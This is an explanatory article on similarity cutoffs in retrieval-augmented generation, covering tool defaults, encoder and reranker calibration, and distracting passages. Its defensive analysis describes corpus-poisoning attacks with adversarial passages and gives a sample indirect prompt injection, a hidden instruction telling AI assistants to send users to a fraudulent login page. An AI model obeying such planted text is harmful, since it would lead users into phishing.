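# Similarity cutoffs in retrieval-augmented generation as a defence against noise and injected text

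## What a similarity cutoff is and what it is meant to stop

A similarity cutoff is the minimum score a passage must reach before a question-answering system passes it to a language model. Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) search a document collection, such as a company's manuals or a library of medical papers, and give the passages they find to a language model, which then answers the query. RAG lets a model answer from material it never saw in training, but the answer then depends on what the search returns. The search can return passages that are irrelevant to the question or that someone wrote to corrupt the answer. Discarding weak matches looks like an easy protection against both, since it takes one line of configuration and no second model.

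### From a document to a prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. By default, OpenAI's *Retrieval* service cuts files into chunks of 800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. An encoder, itself a neural network, then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers also known as its embedding. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, worked with thirteen encoders whose vectors hold between 384 and 2,560 numbers. Each chunk gets one vector, and the whole chunk goes to the model when it matches a query, as AnythingLLM's *Text Splitting & Chunking* explains. A cutoff therefore can't remove one bad sentence from a good chunk, because only the chunk as a whole has a score.

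When a query arrives, the system encodes it too and scores the chunks by how similar their vectors are to the query's. It keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, a rule known as top-k, with k often between 3 and 20. Then it pastes those chunks into a prompt with the user's question, and the language model writes an answer. Some systems add a reranker before building the prompt. This second, slower model reads the query and a chunk together, whereas the encoder processes them separately, and picks perhaps the best five of the first fifty.

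### The score

Two scores are common, the inner product and the cosine. Write the query's vector as q = (q₁, …, qₙ) and the chunk's as c = (c₁, …, cₙ). Then:

q · c = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of q · q. The inner product scales with the lengths of the vectors. The cosine divides by those lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors and runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

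Choosing between the inner product and the cosine can reverse a ranking. Take a query q = (3, 4) and two chunks, A = (4, 3) and B = (12, 5). The inner products are 24 for A and 56 for B, so B ranks first. But q and A have length 5 while B has length 13, so the cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 for A and 56/65 ≈ 0.86 for B, and A ranks first. A cutoff of 0.9 keeps only A when applied to the cosine, but keeps both chunks when applied to the inner product. Systems can avoid the discrepancy by scaling every vector to length 1, which makes the two scores equal and keeps them between −1 and 1. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) assumes this set-up for RAG services. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) attacks older retrievers, which rank by the inner product.

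OpenAI used an encoder to score three sentences against the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 got a cosine of 0.65, although it shares no word with the query. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon got 0.43. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake got 0.28, so even an irrelevant sentence can score above zero.

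### Top-k, and what the cutoff adds

With k = 3, all three sentences go to the model, including the moon cake sentence. Top-k picks the nearest chunks, however far they are from the query. In *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, Microsoft warns developers that a vector search returns k results even for a nonsensical query, provided that the collection holds k documents, whereas a keyword search returns nothing when no document contains the term.

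Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte typed random strings such as "fsaduifhsdaifnjklsdan" into AnythingLLM, a free application for asking questions about one's own documents. The five language models they tested generally refused to answer and treated the input as typing noise, but the retriever still returned its top chunks.

A cutoff adds an absolute condition. For a query q, the system keeps a chunk c only if

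rank(c) ≤ k and s(q, c) ≥ τ

where s is the similarity score, rank(c) is the chunk's place in the list sorted by that score, and τ (tau) is the cutoff. The number of surviving chunks can now be anything from zero to k. On the moon question with k = 3, a τ of 0.3 removes the cake, 0.5 leaves only the landing date, and 0.7 leaves nothing at all.

An experiment by Raelijohn and colleagues indirectly shows how a cutoff affects meaningless queries. Their attacker tries to learn which encoder a system uses by comparing the chunks it returns with those that each known encoder would have returned. Without a cutoff, and with k = 3, all eleven of their random strings revealed the encoder. Nine still did at a cutoff of 0.25, and none did at 0.50, presumably because different encoders then returned the same empty result. The cutoff must also have changed the results for ordinary questions, because the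 number that revealed the encoder fell from 1,249 to 580 at 0.50.

Designers must then decide what to do when no chunk passes the cutoff. Cloudflare's AI Search generates no response in that case, according to Cloudflare's *Result controls*. Marker Inc. Korea's *Similarity Threshold Cutoff*, a filter for RAG pipelines, keeps at least one chunk per query even if every chunk falls short. This spares users an empty result, but it weakens the cutoff for the queries where it is most needed, because the highest-scoring chunk always gets through.

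The order of the two conditions can also matter. If the same score decides both the ranking and the cutoff, the chunks above τ are the top of the list, and either test can come first. The order can change the result in hybrid search, which ranks chunks by a fusion of keyword and vector results. Cloudflare, for example, applies the cutoff to the vector score alone and then trims the list to its maximum length, so a chunk from further down can take the place of one that was filtered out.

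### What common tools do by default

Defaults matter because many deployed systems run on them. LangChain's *as_retriever* describes the default in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The retriever returns the four nearest chunks and applies a minimum score only if the developer selects a different search type. In LlamaIndex, a similar library, the cutoff is a separate filter that the developer inserts between retrieval and answer writing; the example in *Node Postprocessor* uses 0.75. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* gives a default of 0 for its file search tool, which in practice means no cutoff. OpenAI scheduled the Assistants interface to shut down in August 2026, but a user's post in the forum thread *Is score_threshold going to be added to ResponsesAPI?* shows the same 0.0 in its replacement.

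Three other tools ship with a default similarity cutoff: AnythingLLM, whose settings are described in its *Using Documents in Chat*, and RAGFlow and Dify, two platforms for building RAG applications.

| Tool | What the cutoff applies to | Default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | relevance score from 0 to 1 | off; returns the top 4 |
| LlamaIndex | the retriever's score | off; the developer adds the filter |
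| OpenAI file search | the ranker's score, from 0 to 1 | 0; returns up to 20 chunks |
| Microsoft Azure AI Search | vector similarity | off; optional preview feature |
| Cloudflare AI Search | vector similarity, from 0 to 1 | none stated |
| AnythingLLM | vector similarity | 20% |
| RAGFlow | weighted mix of keyword and vector scores | 0.2 |
| Dify | score in the reranking phase | 0.5, without effect unless a reranker is on |

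Dify's 0.5 is the strictest default in the table, but it takes effect only with a reranker, and Dify leaves the reranker off for vector search. A developer who sees 0.5 on the settings page may well have no cutoff.

RAGFlow's cutoff of 0.2 is active, but it hardly fits the definition above, because the default score gives keyword similarity a weight of 0.7 and vector similarity only 0.3. A chunk that shares no keywords with the query needs a vector score of about 0.67 to pass (0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.2), while a chunk with a keyword similarity of 0.3 passes even if its vector score is zero (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). It is therefore easier to get a chunk past the cutoff by copying a few of the query's words than by raising its vector score.

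The evidence on AnythingLLM's default cutoff conflicts. Its documentation gives a default minimum similarity of 20%, but Raelijohn and colleagues observed that its query mode, which restricts answers to the uploaded documents, filtered nothing unless the user set a threshold. They may have run a different version, since the documentation covers only releases from 1.8.5 onwards. Or a 20% minimum may be too low to have a noticeable effect, since nine of the eleven random strings still worked in their own pipeline with a cutoff of 0.25. Either way, the default gives little protection, and AnythingLLM does not present it as a security measure. It advises users who get hallucinations or bad answers to switch the threshold off, because the cutoff may have discarded the chunk that held the answer.

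### Accidents and planted text

A cutoff has two different jobs. One is to remove irrelevant text that nobody deliberately planted. The moon cake sentence is a fairly harmless example, since a model is unlikely to use it to date the landing. Distractors are more dangerous. These are chunks that do not contain the answer but can lead the model to a wrong one. For the moon question, a distractor could be a passage reporting that Apollo 8 orbited the moon in December 1968. The passage is true and gives a date for a flight to the moon, but the date is wrong if the user means the landing.

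The other purpose of a cutoff is to remove poisoned documents, which an attacker places in the collection so that the system retrieves them and changes its answer. An attacker might, for example, plant a fake encyclopaedia entry that puts the first landing in 1971. Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the retrieval step of this attack on search systems. They began each planted passage with a fixed slogan, "OUR OWN GOVERNMENT IS LITERALLY POISONING US WITH CHEMTRAILS", and used an algorithm to choose the rest of the text to make it more similar to a set of questions. With ten such passages in the collection, at least one reached the top 20 results for 59.6% of the test questions on the most vulnerable retriever.

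Indirect prompt injection targets the model's behaviour rather than its facts. The attacker hides instructions in content that the system will retrieve, and the model may obey them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page on the history of lunar flight could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant reading it to send the user to a fraudulent login page. Everything else on the page may be accurate and relevant. Because the system scores each chunk as a whole, a chunk containing the hidden instruction can still pass the cutoff if the text around it is relevant to the query.

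Past similarity scores are a better guide to accidental noise than to injected text. Nobody writes accidental noise to score high, so a developer can record how irrelevant chunks score on last month's queries and reasonably expect similar scores next month. An attacker chooses the words of a planted document and tries to give it a high score, because the document cannot change an answer unless a query retrieves it.

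### Counting the errors

Suppose a collection holds twenty chunks, four of them poisoned, and k is large enough that only the cutoff excludes chunks.

| | In the collection | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and clean | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Irrelevant and clean | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Poisoned | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Recall, the share of relevant chunks that survive the cutoff, falls from 100% to 75% (6/8). Precision, the share of surviving chunks that are relevant, rises from 40% to 67% (6/9). This is the usual trade-off. OpenAI, for example, notes that a higher threshold returns chunks that are more relevant but may exclude useful ones.

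Research on attacks tends to use another pair of measures. The miss rate is the share of poisoned chunks that the filter lets through, here 1/4 or 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean chunks that it removes, here 8/16 or 50%. Six of those eight clean chunks were irrelevant, and the cutoff is also meant to remove irrelevant chunks. The same 50% would be far worse if all eight had been relevant, so a cutoff's false-positive rate means little without its recall.

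### The argument for the defence

The case for using a cutoff as a defence rests on three premises:

1. Scores are comparable enough, from one query to the next, for a single value of τ to serve them all.
2. Harmful text scores low, below τ.
3. Useful text scores high, at τ or above.

If all three hold, the cutoff discards harmful chunks and keeps useful ones. But this requires much more than top-k does. Top-k works well whenever the useful chunks outrank the harmful ones for a given query, whatever their scores. With a fixed cutoff, useful chunks must score above the same number, and harmful ones below it, across all queries.

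Even the vendors' own documentation gives reason to doubt the first premise. AnythingLLM warns that the calculated score depends on the encoder, on how densely vectors fill the collection, and on how vague the query is. A developer can choose the encoder and re-tune τ to suit it, but cannot control how vague the queries are.

The second premise is that both accidental noise and planted text score low. Anyone with labelled data can check the claim about noise, which depends on the encoder and the collection. Whether planted text scores low depends on what attackers will write. If a poisoned document outranks the clean evidence, no value of τ can remove that document and keep the evidence.

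The third premise fails when a chunk answers the question in words that the encoder does not place near it, and the defence then discards a useful passage. The user gets a refusal or a poorer answer, with no sign that the right passage was in the collection but scored a few hundredths below the cutoff.

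## Why one cutoff does not mean the same across models and queries

The meaning of a similarity score changes from one encoder to another, so developers cannot copy a cutoff between systems. It also changes from query to query under the same encoder, which is harder to correct. Both changes weaken the defence's first premise, that scores are comparable enough for one cutoff to serve every query.

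### A bounded number without a fixed meaning

A cosine score of 0.8 means a chunk has an 80% chance of being relevant only if the score is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the chunks scoring 0.8 are relevant. The cosine formula doesn't ensure this, because it only measures an angle, and the encoder's training determines which angles relevant chunks end up at. Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search*, contrast the scores of vector-based retrievers with the outputs of classifiers, which do represent probabilities.

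In some models, training does not determine the cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models simple enough to solve with formulas and proved that their cosines can be arbitrary. For example, a model that bases its predictions on inner products might learn the query vector q = (1, 1) and the chunk vector c = (1, 1), which have an inner product of 2 and a cosine of 1. Tripling the first coordinate of every query vector and dividing the first coordinate of every chunk vector by three changes these to (3, 1) and (1/3, 1). Their inner product is still 2, so the prediction is the same, but the cosine is now 0.6.

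The proof does not apply directly to the encoders in RAG systems, which are neural networks that developers often train on the cosine itself. Their training also does not fix the scale of the cosine scores, but for a different reason.

### How training sets the scale

Developers commonly train encoders with a contrastive loss, a measure of error that compares one relevant passage with several irrelevant ones for the same query. Write s⁺ for the cosine between the query and the relevant passage, and s₁, …, sₘ for the cosines of the irrelevant ones. The loss, as Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024) give it in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, is

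loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₘ/T)) ]

where T is a constant called the temperature. If every cosine for this query rises by the same amount δ, each exponential grows by the factor exp(δ/T). The factor cancels and the loss stays the same. A relevant passage at 0.9 with its rivals at 0.8 therefore gives exactly the same loss as one at 0.4 with its rivals at 0.3. An encoder can't shift each query's scores quite so freely in practice, because all queries share the same chunk vectors, but nothing in the loss ties relevance to a particular score. Rossi and colleagues conclude that cosines are not comparable across queries. They draw the same conclusion about listwise losses, which train an encoder to put a list of candidates in the right order.

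The training temperature affects how widely the scores spread. With T = 1, a lead of 0.05 makes the relevant passage's exponential only 1.05 times as large as a rival's. With T = 0.01, the same lead makes it e⁵ ≈ 148 times as large, so an encoder trained at the lower temperature can reach a low loss even when all its scores are close together. E5, a widely used family of encoders, was trained at a temperature of 0.01, as Tacheny (2026) notes in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*.

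The position of that narrow band depends on the encoder. If vectors of 768 numbers were spread evenly over all directions, the cosines of unrelated texts would mostly fall within a few hundredths of zero (standard deviation 1/√768 ≈ 0.04). But the vectors from trained encoders lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a large positive cosine.

Tacheny compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, which people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86 (1 would be the same order), but their cosine values differed greatly. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% for all-mpnet-base-v2, 82.6% for e5-base-v2 and 84.5% for gte-base. Depending on the encoder, a cosine near 0.8 can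 mean that two sentences say much the same thing or that they are barely related, since pairs near that value had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another.

### The same cutoffs on five encoders

Raelijohn and colleagues had proposed similarity cutoffs as a defence against encoder identification, and they tested how those cutoffs affected retrieval. They ran five encoders on MS MARCO, a benchmark of real Bing queries and passages that people judged for relevance. They retrieved 1,000 chunks per query with each encoder, then applied the same series of cutoffs to remove the low-scoring ones.

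| Encoder | Recall without cutoff | Recall at 0.50 | Recall at 0.60 | Recall at 0.75 | Chunks kept at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 998.6 |
| gtr-t5-base | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.769 | 36.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.965 | 0.932 | 0.818 | 0.394 | 11.9 |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.859 | 0.842 | 0.739 | 0.340 | 29.7 |
| LaBSE | 0.542 | 0.146 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.0 |

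At a cutoff of 0.75, e5-large-v2 loses one or two chunks in a thousand, while LaBSE loses almost all of them. LaBSE is a weak retriever even without a cutoff, because its developers trained it to match sentences with their translations, but the cutoff lowers its recall from 0.542 to almost zero. A developer who copies the 0.75 from LlamaIndex's example could get almost no filtering or almost no results, depending on the encoder.

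Small changes in the cutoff can also have large effects. With gtr-t5-base, a cutoff of 0.60 keeps 999.5 of the 1,000 chunks and 0.75 keeps fewer than 37, so nearly all of the model's scores lie between these values. A cutoff of 0.25 did not change recall for any of the five encoders.

Recall over 1,000 chunks overstates how much a cutoff harms a RAG system that passes only a few chunks to the model. Raelijohn and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant chunk, counting only the top ten. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a cutoff of 0.60 lowered recall by 15 percentage points but the mean reciprocal rank only from 0.305 to 0.300. Most of the relevant chunks it removed ranked so low that top-k would have dropped them anyway. A cutoff of 0.75 lowered the mean reciprocal rank to 0.209, so it also removed many relevant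 chunks from the top ten.

Developers can make up for differences between encoders by re-tuning τ, but queries arrive after they have set it.

### Easy and hard queries

The scores of one encoder also vary with the query. Khramtsova and colleagues list this among the obstacles to comparing retrievers, because it means that there is no common threshold below which a document is more likely to be irrelevant. Suppose an encoder gives these invented scores to two questions about the moon landing:

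| Query | Correct chunk | Best wrong chunk |
|---|---|---|
| When did Apollo 11 land on the moon? | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| what year was that first walk up there | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The easy query names the mission, so even a chunk about Apollo 12 scores 0.71. The hard query is vague, and its correct chunk scores only 0.58. The correct chunk ranks first for both queries, so top-k with k = 1 retrieves the right chunk each time, but no single cutoff τ can do the same. Any τ of 0.71 or lower admits the Apollo 12 chunk for the easy query, and any τ above 0.58 excludes the correct chunk for the hard query. Every cutoff therefore causes at least one of these errors, and a cutoff between the two scores causes both.

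Rossi and colleagues, who work on product search at Walmart, tested a single cutoff on the raw cosine in MS MARCO. They chose one that preserved 95% of the recall, then counted how many of the 1,000 retrieved passages survived for each query. The counts spiked at 0 and 1,000, which means that for many queries the cutoff removed either everything or nothing.

One of their examples is the query "how much does right at home pay", which asks about wages at the care company Right at Home. Of the first ten passages, only the top-ranked one was relevant. The raw cutoff for lists of ten kept all ten, including a passage on what stay-at-home parents should earn and another about a television commercial for the home edition of a game show. With 1,000 candidates, the cutoff chosen for that list length kept 366 passages.

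### Calibration against human ratings

Tacheny proposes to leave the encoder alone and translate its scores. For each encoder, a function g converts the raw cosine s into an estimate of the rating that people would give. The function has to be increasing, so that a higher cosine never yields a lower estimate. The simplest version is an S-shaped curve, also known as Platt scaling:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

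The slope a stretches the encoder's narrow band of cosine scores, and the offset b moves the band's centre to 0.5. With the invented values a = 20 and b = −17.4, a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.20 and a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.65. Even identical texts, which have a cosine of 1, score only 0.93.

Beta calibration removes that ceiling. It first rescales the cosine to u = (s + 1)/2 and then uses

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + a ln u − b ln(1 − u))))

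with a and b positive. Its three parameters let the curve rise at different rates near the bottom and the top of the scale. The third method, isotonic regression, assumes no formula. It fits the best staircase that never goes down, which can give different cosines the same calibrated score.

Tacheny fitted all three on 5,749 rated sentence pairs by minimising the squared difference between g(s) and the human rating, then tested them on the 1,379 other pairs. To measure the remaining error, Tacheny sorted the pairs into ten bins by score and took the expected calibration error:

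ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |mean human rating in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0. The ECE was between 0.042 and 0.359 for raw cosines and between 0.013 and 0.039 for calibrated ones, with little difference between the three calibration methods. At a cutoff of 0.8 on the raw cosine, the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at 0.8 or higher ranged from 29% to 73%, depending on the encoder. After calibration, it was between 79% and 86% for all six encoders. None of the test scores calibrated with the S-shaped curve reached 0.9, so a cutoff at that level would have rejected every pair.

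The values did not hold for two datasets with other rating instructions. In SICK-R and STR-2022, people judged how related two sentences are, and sentences can be closely related without meaning the same thing. The calibrated scores were too low, with errors between 0.064 and 0.140. For three of the six encoders, they were worse than the raw cosine. The error of all-mpnet-base-v2 on SICK-R, for example, rose from 0.041 to about 0.11. Tacheny considers the rating instructions the most likely cause but could not isolate their effect, because the sentences differed too. The encoders remained comparable with one another. On SICK-R, the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair fell from 0.169 to less than 0.08.

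RAG requires another judgement, whether a chunk helps answer a question. A question and its answer are rarely paraphrases, so a map fitted on sentence similarity is unlikely to give the right values. A developer would need rated pairs of queries and chunks, preferably from the same collection.

Even perfect ratings would not solve the problem of easy and hard queries as long as all queries share one map. If g is strictly increasing, then for any query q and chunks c₁ and c₂:

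s(q, c₁) > s(q, c₂) exactly when g(s(q, c₁)) > g(s(q, c₂))

s(q, c) ≥ τ exactly when g(s(q, c)) ≥ g(τ)

The first line means that calibration doesn't change any ranking. The second means that a cutoff of g(τ) on the calibrated score keeps exactly the same chunks as a cutoff of τ on the raw score. Calibration of this kind makes a cutoff easier to choose and to carry over to a new encoder, but it doesn't help to tell good chunks from bad ones. In the moon example, g(0.58) is below g(0.71) whatever the curve, so the correct chunk for the hard query still scores below the wrong chunk for the easy one.

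### A separate map for each query

Rossi and colleagues therefore let the map depend on the query. Their Cosine Adapter is a small neural network that takes the query's vector and outputs the parameters of a curve for that query. The most flexible curve they tried is a power function of the cosine x:

F(x) = sgn(x) · a|x|ᵏ + b, with k between 0 and 2

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. They also tested linear, square-root and quadratic versions, which fix the exponent and leave only a and b to the network. The probability of relevance is then p = 1/(1 + exp(−F(x))), and a single cutoff on p applies to all queries.

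The training loss gives p an absolute meaning. With y = 1 for a relevant passage and y = 0 for an irrelevant one, the loss for each pair is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Each pair contributes separately, so raising all of a query's scores by the same amount changes this loss, although it did not change the contrastive loss. The encoder stays fixed during this training. At retrieval time, the network runs once per query, and applying the curve takes only a few operations per chunk.

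The linear version is enough to fix the moon example. Suppose the adapter outputs a = 20 and b = −16 for the easy query. The correct chunk's 0.88 becomes a probability of 0.83, and the wrong chunk's 0.71 becomes 0.14. For the hard query it outputs a = 20 and b = −10.4, which turns the correct chunk's 0.58 into 0.77 and the wrong chunk's 0.45 into 0.20. A cutoff of 0.5 now keeps both correct chunks and removes both wrong ones.

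On MS MARCO, Rossi and colleagues set each method's cutoff to keep 95% of the recall, then compared the irrelevant passages that each let through. Precision is very low for all of them because most queries have only one relevant passage.

| Candidates per query | Score used | Precision | Passages removed | Queries left with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | raw cosine | 0.28% | 64.9% | 0.60% |
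| 1,000 | Cosine Adapter (power) | 0.66% | 84.9% | 0.04% |
| 10 | raw cosine | 8.3% | 16.5% | 2.02% |
| 10 | cosine divided by the query's top score | 9.3% | 25.1% | 0% |
| 10 | Cosine Adapter (power) | 8.7% | 20.4% | 2.15% |

With 1,000 candidates, the adapter more than doubles precision. The gain is small with lists of ten, which are closer to what a RAG system uses. Dividing each cosine by the highest one for the same query did better than the adapter on these shorter lists. But that rule always keeps the top chunk, even for a nonsensical query. It would also help an attacker whose planted document ranks first, because that document's high score would lower the relative scores of all the clean chunks.

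The adapter improved precision more in Walmart's product search. On 1,000 queries with ten products each, again at 95% recall, the linear adapter raised precision from the raw cutoff's 57% to 64% with an encoder trained on a contrastive loss. With an encoder trained on a listwise loss, the square-root version raised it from 52% to 62%. Walmart then tested the filter on its live site with a cautious cutoff that preserved 99% of the recall. The precision of the first five products rose by about 5% among queries whose top results changed, but the number of orders did not change measurably.

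The 5% of recall that the cutoff loses is concentrated in certain kinds of query. On MS MARCO, the queries that lost relevant passages tended to contain rare words ("what is einstein neem oil good for") or misspellings ("sydeny climate"). At Walmart, they contained rare brand names, numbers or misspellings. A company's RAG system probably receives many such queries, containing part numbers and internal project names. The adapter also needs labelled examples from each new collection, which many RAG developers do not have.

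The adapter is a limited defence against planted text because its only inputs are the cosine and the query's vector. It can use these to estimate how high a relevant chunk should score, but not to check whether a chunk's content is true. Its curves also preserve the ranking within each query, so it doesn't help against a poisoned document that outranks the correct chunk.

### Reranker scores and probabilities of relevance

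A reranker can change the order because it reads the query and the chunk together. Whether its score has an absolute meaning also depends on training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes two common methods: training on one query–document pair at a time with a yes-or-no label, or on a whole list of candidates at once. As with the contrastive loss, adding the same amount to all of one query's scores usually does not change the loss in list training.

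Scales also differ between products. The reranker in *Querit-Reranker* (2026) estimates the probabilities of low and high relevance and combines them into a score between −1 and 1. If −1 stands for low relevance and 1 for high relevance, a cutoff of 0.5 requires a 75% probability of high relevance. With a reranker that outputs the probability directly, the same cutoff requires only 50%.

*System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) tested whether a cutoff of 0.5 means the same across rerankers. It also tested decision models, a new kind of model that answers a question about a text with a probability instead of generated words. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026 and advertised its probabilities as calibrated. Each model scored the same 100 keyword-search results per query from five years of the TREC Deep Learning track, a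 series of search evaluations whose human judgments also cover many irrelevant passages. The table gives F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Calibration error | Passages kept at 0.5 (of 100) | F₁ at 0.5 | F₁ gained with each collection's best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 0.075 | 16.0 | 54.7 | 1.7 |
| Dinzinger and colleagues' own 27B reranker | 0.110 | 7.9 | 48.3 | 5.9 |
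| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.231 | 29.3 | 48.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.257 | 32.2 | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Set-Encoder-large | 0.495 | 52.2 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 0.511 | 58.4 | 31.8 | 14.9 |

Rerankers have this problem too, since the number of surviving passages ranges from about 8 to 58. Dify's default reranker score cutoff of 0.5 would be strict with one of these models and lenient with another. A good ranking does not guarantee a usable cutoff either. Set-Encoder-large ranked results as well as Jev across ten test collections, but it kept a much worse set at 0.5.

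Jev's result is more encouraging, since 0.5 was close to the best cutoff on every collection. But its calibration depended on how the prompt worded the question. When Dinzinger and colleagues asked whether the passage answers the query, Jev's calibration error was 0.075. When they asked whether the passage is relevant, and defined relevance a little more loosely, the error rose to 0.224, while the ranking hardly changed. A developer who rewords the question may therefore have to set the cutoff again.

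Better calibration does not make up for a worse ranking. Kev-4B, a decision model, was better calibrated than Prism-4B, a reranker built on the same language model, with a calibration error of 0.132 against 0.218. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the set Prism-4B kept had the higher F₁, 51.0 against 42.6.

Recalibrating a reranker on unrepresentative data can make its cutoff unreliable. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on MS MARCO queries, which have about one relevant passage each, and applied it to the TREC queries, which have many more. The resulting probabilities were far too low. For Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, the calibration error improved from 0.511 to 0.226, but F₁ at a cutoff of 0.5 fell from 31.8 to 6.3. The average error decreased because most passages are irrelevant and now had suitably low scores, but hardly any relevant passages still reached 0.5.

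Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, tested Jev and a similar service, OpenAI Decisions, as a second stage behind an ordinary encoder. They used SciFact, with 300 scientific claims and 5,183 documents. The encoder, BGE-M3, retrieved 50 documents per claim, and each service then estimated the probability that a document contained information relevant to assessing the claim. The top five results included 72% of the relevant documents with the encoder alone, 80% with OpenAI Decisions and 83% with Jev. Neither service could have exceeded 87%, because the encoder had not retrieved the remaining relevant documents. Jev took about three seconds and cost about 0.16 US cents per query, while the encoder took less than a tenth of a second.

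These gains are in ranking and do not show that the probabilities are suitable for a cutoff. Tatar and Şener did not evaluate calibration or choose a threshold, but they found that OpenAI's service gave 78% of the retrieved documents a probability of exactly zero. Any cutoff above zero removes all of those documents, so lowering it slightly would not recover any that are relevant.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability measures only how likely a passage is to meet the criterion the developer chose. SciFact counts evidence against a claim as relevant, so a forged study that contradicts the claim should get a high score. If the criterion is whether a passage answers the query, a planted encyclopaedia entry that dates the first moon landing to 1971 meets it for "When did we go to the moon?", and a well-calibrated model could correctly give the entry a probability near 1.

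## Whether weakly matching text is the text that misleads models

Most experiments contradict the second premise, that harmful text scores low, even for accidental noise. The premise should be easiest to defend there, since nobody wrote that text to score high. Among passages that lack the answer, those that resemble the question or the right passage usually do more damage than unrelated ones. But a large amount of unrelated text in a prompt can reduce accuracy as much as a few close matches.

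### Three kinds of text without the answer

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tests small language models on questions that people typed into Google, such as "When was the last time anyone was on the moon?" The answer is December 1972. A search could return three kinds of passage that don't contain the answer.

| Kind | Example | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | "A sourdough starter needs flour, water and several days at room temperature." | It offers nothing to confuse with the answer. |
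| Text on the same topic | "Lunar soil is a fine grey powder that meteorite impacts have produced." | It shares the subject but gives no date. |
| Text that nearly answers | "Apollo 16 astronauts walked on the moon in April 1972." | It gives a true date for a moonwalk, but not the last one. |

An encoder will usually rank them in this order, with random text at the bottom. OpenAI's three moon sentences followed the same pattern, with the moon cake lowest and the landing date highest. The Apollo 16 sentence would probably score close to a sentence with the right answer, since the two could differ by little more than a mission number and a month. A cutoff can therefore remove the sourdough passage easily, and perhaps the lunar soil passage, but it is unlikely to remove the Apollo 16 passage without also risking the removal of the passage with the answer.

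### Measuring how much a passage misleads

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, treat distraction as a matter of degree. They give a language model a question q and a single passage p that lacks the answer, and tell the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

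DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A value of 0.9 means the model would attempt an answer nine times out of ten. The measure takes little compute because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't generate any text. It doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one that the model remembers from training, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question, where the model's memory should affect all the scores about equally.

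They took 4,700 questions from four public question sets and obtained misleading passages in two ways. The first was ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia with the encoder E5-base, with and without a reranker that rescored the top 20. They also tried a modified search that looks for passages close to the question but far from the answer. It subtracts the answer's vector from the query's:

E(q, a) = E_query(q) − λ E_document(a)

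where λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. The second way was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four types. One type only discusses a related topic. The other three mention a wrong answer but qualify it, as part of a hypothetical situation, as a misconception or as an uncertain claim. For the moon question, an uncertain claim might be "The last moonwalk may have taken place in 1974."

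A separate model then checked the passages and excluded any that contained or implied the correct answer. This step matters because top-ranked "irrelevant" search results often contain answers that nobody has labelled. Any such passages that the check missed would rank high and lead the tested model to respond, which the measure would count as distraction. Some of the effect of rank described below could come from such mistakes.

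For all seven language models, which ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the highest-ranked passages were the most distracting on average, and the effect weakened down the list. Adding the reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that passages that mislead the retrieval system also tend to mislead the language model. A reranker discards the more obvious mistakes, so those left at the top are more convincing. They cite a similar 2024 result by Jin and colleagues, in which RAG systems made more errors with irrelevant passages from a strong retriever than from a weak one.

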